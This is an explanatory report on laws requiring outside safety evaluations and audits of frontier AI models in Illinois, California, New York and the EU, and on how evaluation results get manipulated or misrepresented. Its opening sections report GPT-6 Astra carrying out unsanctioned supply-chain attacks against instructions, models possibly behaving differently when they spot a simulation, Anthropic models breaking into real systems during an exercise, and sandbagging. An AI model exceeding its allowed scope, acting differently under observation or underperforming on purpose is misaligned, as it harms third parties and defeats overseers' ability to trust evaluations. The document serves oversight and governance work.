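# Independent safety evaluations of frontier AI models as a legal requirement, and how to detect manipulated or misrepresented results

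## What a safety evaluation claims, and where the claim can be falsified

Frontier models, such as those behind the best-known chatbots, are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and other data. The models can then write software, answer scientific questions and, given tools, work through long tasks on a computer by themselves. Definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, includes every system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Lawmakers usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training.

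Some of the abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous. For example, a model that can find security holes in a company's network can do so for the company or for a thief. Developers and outside bodies therefore run safety evaluations, such as simulated network attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds imitation company networks called cyber ranges, gives a model initial access to one and tells it to take over the rest. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

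### What the test measures

The Last Ones measures dangerous capability, meaning what a model can do when someone directs it to attack. To find the limit of that capability, evaluators often switch off the model's safeguards, which are the filters and refusals its developer adds for public use. AISI switched them off for its tests on Zero Energy, a harder range in which its engineers had not planted an attack route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not describe those OpenAI models with their safeguards on.

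A network attack can also test a model's behaviour, meaning what it tends to do without being told. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a simulated security exercise that tested whether the model would attack targets outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI said the main weakness of these figures is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result.

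Testing the strength of safeguards means turning the filters back on and having someone try to get the model to produce the attack anyway. A model could do badly on the capability test but well on the behaviour and safeguard tests, and all three results could be true. "The model passed its safety evaluation" is therefore hardly a claim until someone specifies the test.

A complete claim needs several qualifications. For example, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. Without the budget, the success rate or the proviso, the sentence would claim much more than the test showed.

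### Evaluation, verification and audit

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot complete The Last Ones. Someone who obtains the model and runs the range is evaluating it. Someone who checks the developer's logs to see whether it made the ten attempts it reported, with the budget it stated, is doing verification, which Brundage and colleagues define as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An auditor examines more broadly whether the developer's claims hold and whether its practices meet a stated standard, such as a statute or the developer's own safety framework, the published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The auditor would want to know whether the company ran the range before release, who saw the result and what they did about it, and might also rerun the range.

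A company may follow its written procedure exactly and still use a test too easy to reveal anything. An audit that checks only compliance would find nothing wrong.

Writers use the terms for safety evaluation loosely. Brundage and colleagues extend "evaluation" to the study of whole organisations, while *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the civil liberties group CDT, puts everything under "third-party AI assessment". The difference matters because legal texts differ in what they require. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, California's new statutes define a covered audit by the controls a company needs to comply with state law, but do not require any developer to obtain one. Kahn (2026) explains in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that the code of practice under the EU's AI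 Act asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access for testing, though the Act does not explicitly call for audits of how companies evaluate their models.

### Five stages of a result

Before a result reaches the public, someone chooses the model, runs the test, computes the score, writes the report and makes a statement about it. Honest mistakes happen at every stage. So can three kinds of distortion:

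- Manipulation is changing the model, the test or the choice of results so that the outcome misleads.
- Interference is pressure on the evaluator or its sources, or limits on its work, that change what it can find or say.
- Misrepresentation is a false or misleading statement about an evaluation or a safety framework, including a misleading omission.

A developer can misrepresent a perfectly sound test, and an evaluator can report with complete honesty on a model that somebody weakened beforehand.

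A product name does not identify which model was tested, because developers save many versions, known as checkpoints, during training. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint that finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the newer one, so this comparison alone would not prove an improvement. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. An evaluator who receives an old checkpoint by mistake will publish an outdated figure. A developer that deliberately supplies a weaker checkpoint, or leaves safeguards on so that refusals look like inability, has manipulated the evaluation.

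A badly configured router in AISI's Zero Energy test let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network and skip part of the intended route, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in its virtual machines, and no human defenders were watching. All of this made the attack easier. Mistakes in test set-ups can also do real damage. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during what should have been an exercise because a third-party environment was left open to the internet.

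Other choices make a model look weaker. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens and runs models through a simple harness (the software, tools and instructions through which a model runs), and both choices understate what recent models can do. AISI accepts this to keep results comparable over the years, and it has published its reason. A developer that chose the same limit to keep a dangerous score low, without saying so, would be manipulating the result. An outsider could not tell the two cases apart from the configuration alone, because the setting would be identical.

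Restrictions on assessors' contact with employees can also interfere with an evaluation. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". One of the four, Apollo Research, disclosed that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others. It is hard to know from outside whether such a rule changes what the assessors find, because there is no record of employees who decide not to contact them.

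**The score.** An evaluator can score the same runs in several ways. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attacks and completed an average of 22 of 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a third method, which groups the steps into 9 milestones. It is fair to say either that Mythos Preview failed seven times in ten or that it got about two thirds of the way through on average, but the two descriptions leave different impressions.

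Chance also makes results harder to judge. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of attack ranges from a Chinese-led laboratory project, found high variance from run to run. A model that truly succeeds 30% of the time will fail every attempt about one time in three if it gets three attempts (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), but less than 3% of the time if it gets ten. An evaluator short of money might stop at three and get it wrong in good faith, whereas a developer that ran ten and reported three convenient ones would be manipulating the choice of results. The success rate also depends on how unfinished runs are counted. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run it *completed*, but counting interrupted runs as failures would give a lower rate.

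Whoever writes the evaluation report decides which test conditions to mention. Omitting that the safeguards were off would make the public product look more dangerous than the test showed, and omitting a small token budget would make the model look safer. Some details can be withheld for good reason. In a piece that AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for openness about purpose and method but would withhold sensitive test material, since publishing it could help attackers and let the questions leak into later training data. Evaluators may also face pressure over what they report. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, refuse payment that depends on their findings and have protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

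A public statement can misrepresent an evaluation result even when every word of it can be defended. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* is based on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median run took about 15 hours, but the article includes that figure further down, so anyone who reads that far is correctly informed. A developer would be misrepresenting AISI's findings, however, if it wrote that AISI found the first Mythos Preview checkpoint unable to complete an attack on industrial control systems. The model did fail Cooling Tower, which simulates such a target, but AISI had explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and that the failure does not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems.

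### The incentive reverses with the measure

Developers have an incentive to inflate scores on tests of useful skills such as coding, where beating a rival wins customers, but to lower scores on tests of dangerous capability, where a high score can bring delay, expensive safeguards and unwelcome attention. Brundage and colleagues describe the underlying conflict: companies judge whether their own systems are too risky to release while pursuing speed and market position, and safety teams come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early.

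The methods for raising a usefulness score also differ from those for lowering a danger score. To raise a usefulness score, a developer can allow generous budgets and many attempts, report the best result, or tolerate contamination (test questions or answers in the training data). To lower a danger score, it can put less effort into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability, or train the model to underperform, which is one form of sandbagging. A reviewer who looks only for inflated scores will miss the methods that lower danger scores. Defenders pay for the same network attack skills that regulators fear, so a developer may want one result to look impressive in a sales pitch and modest in a safety document.

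Success in an evaluation is also stronger evidence than failure. A model that takes over a cyber range has shown that it can do so under those conditions, even if they were generous, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have had too few tokens, poor tools or a reason to underperform. Low scores on dangerous capabilities therefore need more scrutiny than high ones, and they are also the scores a developer would prefer to publish.

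### Why use outsiders, and why not rely on them

Outside checks are needed first because much of the evidence is confidential. A member of the public cannot rerun Zero Energy on an unreleased checkpoint or read the training data. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the material OpenAI's assessors may receive includes checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, most of which could never be published. Somebody has to examine this material on the public's behalf, and the developer has a conflict of interest. The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts that outsiders can confirm claims, use independent methods and supply missing expertise. There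 is some evidence that outside testing works, since tests by AISI and its American counterpart before release have found problems that developers then fixed.

Relying on outside evaluations has drawbacks in cost, security and method. Deeper audits cost more, and if only some companies submit to them, the careful ones bear an expense that their rivals avoid. Giving outsiders access to a model's internals also creates more ways for someone to steal or misuse it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no settled way to balance that danger against meaningful access, and not much consensus on protocols or disclosure. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. He cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that without access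 to people, a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Companies may also fail to act on good findings. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them, though a developer that fixed a problem quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as unresponsive on that measure. These are serious objections to treating an outside evaluation as a certificate of safety, but they are a much weaker defence of self-assessment, since a developer's own staff work with the same immature methods and have more to lose from a bad result.

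## Establish which evaluation or audit the law requires

As of December 2026, Illinois was the only American state with a law requiring developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement takes effect in 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their evaluations, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The European Union (EU) requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models but leaves the use of outside evaluators to a voluntary code.

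| Instrument | Who owes the duty | Outside check | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Annual independent audit of compliance | From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |
| California SB 53 | The same | None required; the model report states how far outsiders took part | In force since 1 January 2026 |
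| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | None required; same disclosure as California | From 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | No duty to obtain an audit; auditors must register | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation required, but not expressly by outsiders | Duty since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
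| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | External evaluation, with two exemptions | Voluntary, since 2025 |

### Who the state laws cover

The three state laws on developers share two thresholds. A frontier developer trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have duties that involve outsiders. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish a model report, but the report only needs to contain basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions.

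The count of operations includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and other material modifications. For example, a model whose original training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold, but another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) therefore advises companies that retrain frontier models to check whether the law now covers them. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

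Under the revenue test, a start-up that spends billions on training but sells very little is not a large frontier developer, unless its affiliates have enough revenue. New York's original law would probably have covered such a start-up, because it applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended law uses revenue instead. According to Cooley, the amendments also removed models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. A distilled model now counts only if its own training passes the threshold.

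All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", which is much narrower than what most people would call safety. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so an evaluator who shows that a model can recite dangerous facts also has to check whether they are already available in sources such as textbooks.

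### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The audit it requires covers compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, which contains the rules on the safety framework, the model reports, the regular summaries of risk from the developer's internal use of its models, and the ban on materially false statements. Incident reporting, registration with the state and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the compulsory audit does not cover them. A developer can add them by contract, and whoever commissions the work should settle this before agreeing a price. Lawyers have described the audit more broadly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, says that the auditor checks compliance with the Act's obligations, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level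 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a similar account.

Section 10 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The auditor therefore compares the developer's conduct with its framework. If the framework says that a named executive will review every cyber range result before release, the auditor can look for a record of each review. The Act does not require the auditor to rerun any test or judge whether it was hard enough, so a developer with a weak framework could get a clean report.

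The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Krywko reported that nobody has written a standard for a rigorous AI audit. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to meet these conditions at first, since accounting firms may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the requirement takes effect.

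The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people to be responsible and given them real authority;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit, the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
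- the method and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The word "substantially" gives the auditor some discretion. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same missed review is a material deviation, so the explanation of each judgement will probably be more informative than the overall verdict.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

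The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, and if they request access, the Act entitles them only to a version with permitted redactions. A separate clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the Illinois General Assembly evidently expected that the state might obtain them. But section 10 does not require the developer to hand one over, so the developer initially decides what its regulators can read.

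### Working out the Illinois date

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. For example, a company with revenue of $800 million in 2026 starts to train its first frontier model on 1 December 2027. It qualifies that day because its revenue in the preceding calendar year was high enough. Its duty begins 90 days later, on 29 February 2028.

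A company that already has a frontier model but first passes $500 million of revenue during 2027 qualifies on 1 January 2028, when 2027 becomes the preceding year. Its duty begins on 31 March 2028. For any developer that qualifies by 3 October 2027, the duty begins on 1 January 2028.

The duty to "annually retain" an auditor starts on these dates. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the 30-day publication period begins only when the developer receives the report. A slow audit could therefore delay publication of its findings for a long time, although the Attorney General might argue that an audit lasting more than a year is not annual. The engagement contract should set a delivery date for the report.

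Auditors may also have little to examine at first. The Illinois duty to have a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts work that week will find no history of compliance with it. However, developers that California's law covers will have two years of frameworks and model reports made under that law.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large frontier developer to summarise in each model report its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A developer that involved no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. In its safety framework, the developer must also describe its approach to using third parties. Latham & Watkins distinguish this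 from an audit mandate because the developer sets the policy itself.

California law requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework promises outside testing before every major release, the developer must keep that promise for as long as it remains in the framework. The developer can weaken the promise, but it must then publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. Anyone trying to establish what outside testing a company owes should therefore read the company's current framework as well as the statute, and save a dated copy of the framework.

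New York's RAISE Act no longer requires an audit. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to hire a third party every year to check their compliance and publish a redacted report. But Hochul signed on condition that lawmakers would amend the Act in 2026, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* noted that nobody had publicly clarified whether the audit requirement would survive. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed it and brought most of the law into line with California's SB 53. SB 53 doesn't require third-party audits either, although California's own policy working group had recommended them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

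Older summaries of the RAISE Act are therefore unreliable on the current rule. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could ask for more detail about outside evaluations, but its power to bring back a compulsory audit is much more doubtful, because the legislature deliberately removed that requirement.

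### California regulates the auditors

Two further California laws, signed on 9 September 2026, concern auditors. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to Mondaq, an auditor must supply its contact details, the California laws it audits against, its certifications, a description of its services, and an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. It must also keep audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years and follow conflict-of-interest rules.

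An AB 1405 report must state the audit's scope, its results with supporting documentation, remedies for any deficiencies, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and the audit's limitations. The Illinois list does not include limitations, but an auditor preparing one report for both states should include them because readers need to know what the auditor could not examine.

Registration allows an auditor to do business but does not test its skill, so a company that advertises an audit by a "registered" auditor in 2029 will not be showing customers that the auditor is competent. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations", which requires an auditor to demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the methods for doing so. Auditors with the credential must then report each year to the agency and the legislature on their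 methods, governance and relevant sources of funding.

Developers would buy such an audit mainly for legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, SB 813 makes the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit that listed a serious deficiency could presumably hurt a developer that had done nothing about it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports one lawsuit over harm from models, which California's Attorney General filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents.

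Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, of 18 September 2026, brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must now publish the criteria for the voluntary credential by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December for the key registry work. The later date is the safer reading, but auditors should check the order itself before making plans. Compulsory registration still starts in 2029.

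The order also asked officials and outside experts to consider stronger measures, including independent auditors on site at frontier developers, external verification of safety filings, and an emergency shutdown mechanism. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order did not itself require companies to install a shutdown mechanism. The order also did not place auditors inside any company.

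### What the European Union requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 55 does not specify who does the testing. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

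The Code of Practice gives the details in Appendix 3.5 of its Safety and Security chapter, which commits signatories to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to their own staff. This commitment is separate from the free access for external evaluators that Kahn described. It has two exemptions.

The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been through the process. The developer must show, among other things, that the new model raises no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, and has no known differences that could be expected to increase the risk. The comparison is made separately for each systemic risk, so a model might be exempt from external testing for biological weapons but still need it for cyberattacks.

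A low score caused by poor elicitation can help exempt the model from the external test that might have exposed the poor elicitation. Anyone checking a claim of similar safety should ask how the developer ran both models, and with what budget and tools.

The second exemption applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example. A developer that uses this exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are so scarce that a developer could need the exemption in good faith, but it should be able to show when it started looking, whom it approached and why each candidate was unsuitable or refused.

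Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duty to evaluate under Article 55 binds developers whether they sign or not. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until Europe adopts a harmonised standard. A developer that does not sign must use other adequate means to show the European Commission that it complies. It could try to do so with internal testing alone, but the Commission may not accept that as adequate, and it has had the power to enforce the duty since August 2026. Developers of models placed on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

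### Federal bills, orders and pledges

Federal law has no counterpart to the Illinois audit. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the American AI Security Act are bills that have not become law, and Anthropic's draft bill is a company's proposal to lawmakers. Any bill not enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a member of the next Congress would have to reintroduce it.

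In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI safety. Latham & Watkins say it creates a voluntary government review of new frontier models, so a developer that declines the review breaks no law. The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory that fails to appoint the auditor breaks a public promise, but nobody has the power under the accord to enforce it.

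A federal rule could affect the Illinois audit in two ways. First, Illinois lets a developer follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state Act, but only if that text requires independent third-party audits that are at least substantially equivalent. The June order's voluntary review does not appear to meet that condition. Second, Congress could override the state laws, as the White House urged it to do in March 2026. Cooley noted at the time that state laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

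There was little sign of a congressional override by December. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that the idea was "basically off the table" for the last weeks of the outgoing Congress. This is weak evidence, because it is hearsay from a campaigner for California's plan. He considers a court challenge the bigger danger to state rules. A developer planning for 2028 should therefore prepare for the Illinois audit while watching Congress and the courts.

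### Who should do the testing

One argument for relying on disclosure, at least at first, is that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write good tests into law. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes this as an evidence dilemma, in which a rule made too early may entrench a poor method, while delay may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Because companies hold much of the expertise, SB 53 lets them design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence for government bodies to check. The resulting reports can inform stricter laws.

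Disclosure is a reasonable way to begin. But a developer's summary is weak evidence about what the developer left out, and an official who receives only summaries has little to check them against. Disclosure is also least informative about companies that used no outside evaluators, where an outside check would be most useful.

Private evaluators can supply that check, and some already have the necessary staff and methods. But Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, so that the companies will want to work with them again. Illinois forbids payment that depends on an audit's result, but it lets the developer choose the auditor, so an auditor can still lose next year's contract over a harsh report.

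Public testers avoid this problem because a government body such as AISI does not need a developer's repeat business. It can also build demanding tests such as the cyber ranges without first finding a client to pay for them. The EU has gone furthest in giving a public authority legal power to evaluate models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. However, governments have to find scarce specialists, and their willingness to test depends on who holds office. A public tester that has no power to demand access also sees only what developers agree to show it.

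Four experts in technology policy and AI governance (Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich) advised on a report that California's Government Operations Agency published in November 2026. They proposed that the state set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing by licensed private organisations throughout training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that these organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

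This would repair several weaknesses of the Illinois audit. Testers would measure models against the state's standard as well as the company's own promises, and the regulator would not have to rely on a copy that the developer had redacted. CalMatters reports that the experts also want the state to be able to revoke the licence of an auditor that lacks independence or expertise, and to consider assigning auditors to evaluations so that developers no longer hire them. Assigning auditors is the most important of these ideas because it deals directly with the pressure that Saurous described. The experts also recommend funding public computing through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This could make matters worse by raising the cost of evaluation, unless lawmakers also fixed how much evaluation each company must buy.

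None of this is legally binding yet. California's legislature returned on 7 December 2026, the earliest date for new bills. Wiblin reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

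## Judge whether the evaluator is independent

An evaluator is independent of a developer when the developer cannot reward or punish it for what it finds, and when it has no reason of its own to prefer one result. Hardly any evaluator of frontier models fully meets this definition, because developers supply the models, much of the money and many of the trained staff. Judging independence therefore requires finding out which ties exist and how much each could affect the result. Most of this information is in contracts, accounts and staff records. An evaluator's own assurance is less reliable, because people can favour a client without noticing.

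### Six questions to ask

| Question | Evidence to ask for | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | A list of the candidates, their proposals and the reasons for rejecting each | The developer rejected a candidate because its methods were too demanding |
| Who pays, and on what condition? | The contract, the invoices, a list of free services, and the developer's share of the evaluator's income | Payment or renewal depends on the result |
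| Who sets the scope? | Every draft of the test plan, with the author of each change | The developer removed a test and the report does not mention it |
| What other business or staff ties exist? | Signed declarations of shares, grants, consulting, past jobs and job talks, from the organisation and from each person on the team | A team member owns shares in the developer or is negotiating for a job there |
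| Does the evaluator review its own work? | A list of everything the evaluator has built for the developer or advised it on | The evaluator tests a safeguard that it helped to design |
| Who can end the engagement? | The termination clause and any notices under it | The developer can stop the work at will and keep its reasons private |

The way a developer chooses its evaluator can bias the result even if the other five answers are perfect. Suppose a developer asks four evaluators how they would test for cyber capability, then hires the one that proposes the smallest token budget. That evaluator can work with complete freedom and still produce the low score the developer wanted. Nothing in the contract will look wrong, so a reviewer needs to see the rejected proposals. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable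 auditor.

A large enough fixed fee can also create dependence. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year, including $1 million from one developer, and that developer also gives it $500,000 in free credits for using the developer's models. The accounts might show that the developer supplies 25% of the evaluator's income, but with the credits included it supplies $1.5 million out of $4.5 million, or a third. Neither Illinois nor California sets a limit on this share. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed company, or a similar client, supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees two years running. That is a reasonable warning level for evaluators too. Small evaluators will often exceed it, and they should then disclose the percentage in their reports.

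Credits for using the developer's model are hard to classify because evaluators cannot work without access to it. They are a working expense if the evaluator can use them only for the agreed tests. If it can also use them for its other research, they are a gift, and the developer can stop giving them after an unwelcome report.

Developers often have good reasons to comment on an evaluation's scope, because they know their systems best and some tests would expose security secrets. A change in scope is therefore weak evidence of interference by itself, and a reviewer should look for changes that the report conceals. The reviewer should also check the termination clause, because an evaluator that loses its contract after showing the developer early results may never publish them. A safer contract runs for a fixed period, lets the developer end it early only for a serious breach, and requires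 both sides to publish the reason for any termination.

Evaluators should be disqualified if their payment depends on the result or if they would be reviewing their own work. Those who were employed by the developer three years ago usually need only disclose it.

### What the legal tests leave out

Illinois has the shortest test. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarizes it as two bans, one on financial interests and one on pay that depends on the result. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but lawyers could argue about a consulting contract or a gift of credits. The Act also does not specify which personal conflicts in the audit report would disqualify someone.

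California's AB 1405 is broader. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not conduct a covered audit if it has an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit is not, by itself, such an interest. AB 1405 also has three specific rules:

- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any system, control or assessment that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
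- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the preceding 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or material participation in it.

The two laws would treat some common ties differently:

| Tie | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor owns shares in the developer | Barred | Almost certainly barred |
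| The fee depends on the result | Barred | Not named, but almost certainly barred |
| The auditor helped to build the control under audit | Not named | Barred if its part was material |
| A team member left the developer six months ago | Listed in the report if it is a conflict | Barred if the person's old job involved the subject of the audit |
| The lead auditor joins the developer a month after the audit | Not covered | Allowed if the talks began afterwards |
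| The developer gives the auditor free credits | Unclear | Barred only if they would be expected to impair objectivity |
| The auditor hopes for next year's contract | Not covered | Probably not covered |

California's independence standards, which Mondaq calls rigorous, are stricter than those of Illinois, but AB 1405 is weak on what happens after the audit. An earlier draft, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing. Lawmakers dropped that rule, so an auditor who wants to work for the developer can write a lenient report and apply once the audit is over. Restoring the ban by contract may be hard because California law, which the draft expressly overrode, voids most agreements that restrict where people may work. Requiring the auditor to disclose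 any such move during the following year is more practical. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between auditors and developers.

Licensed accountants can satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's rules, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm should therefore state which rules it applied, so that readers know what "independent" means in its report.

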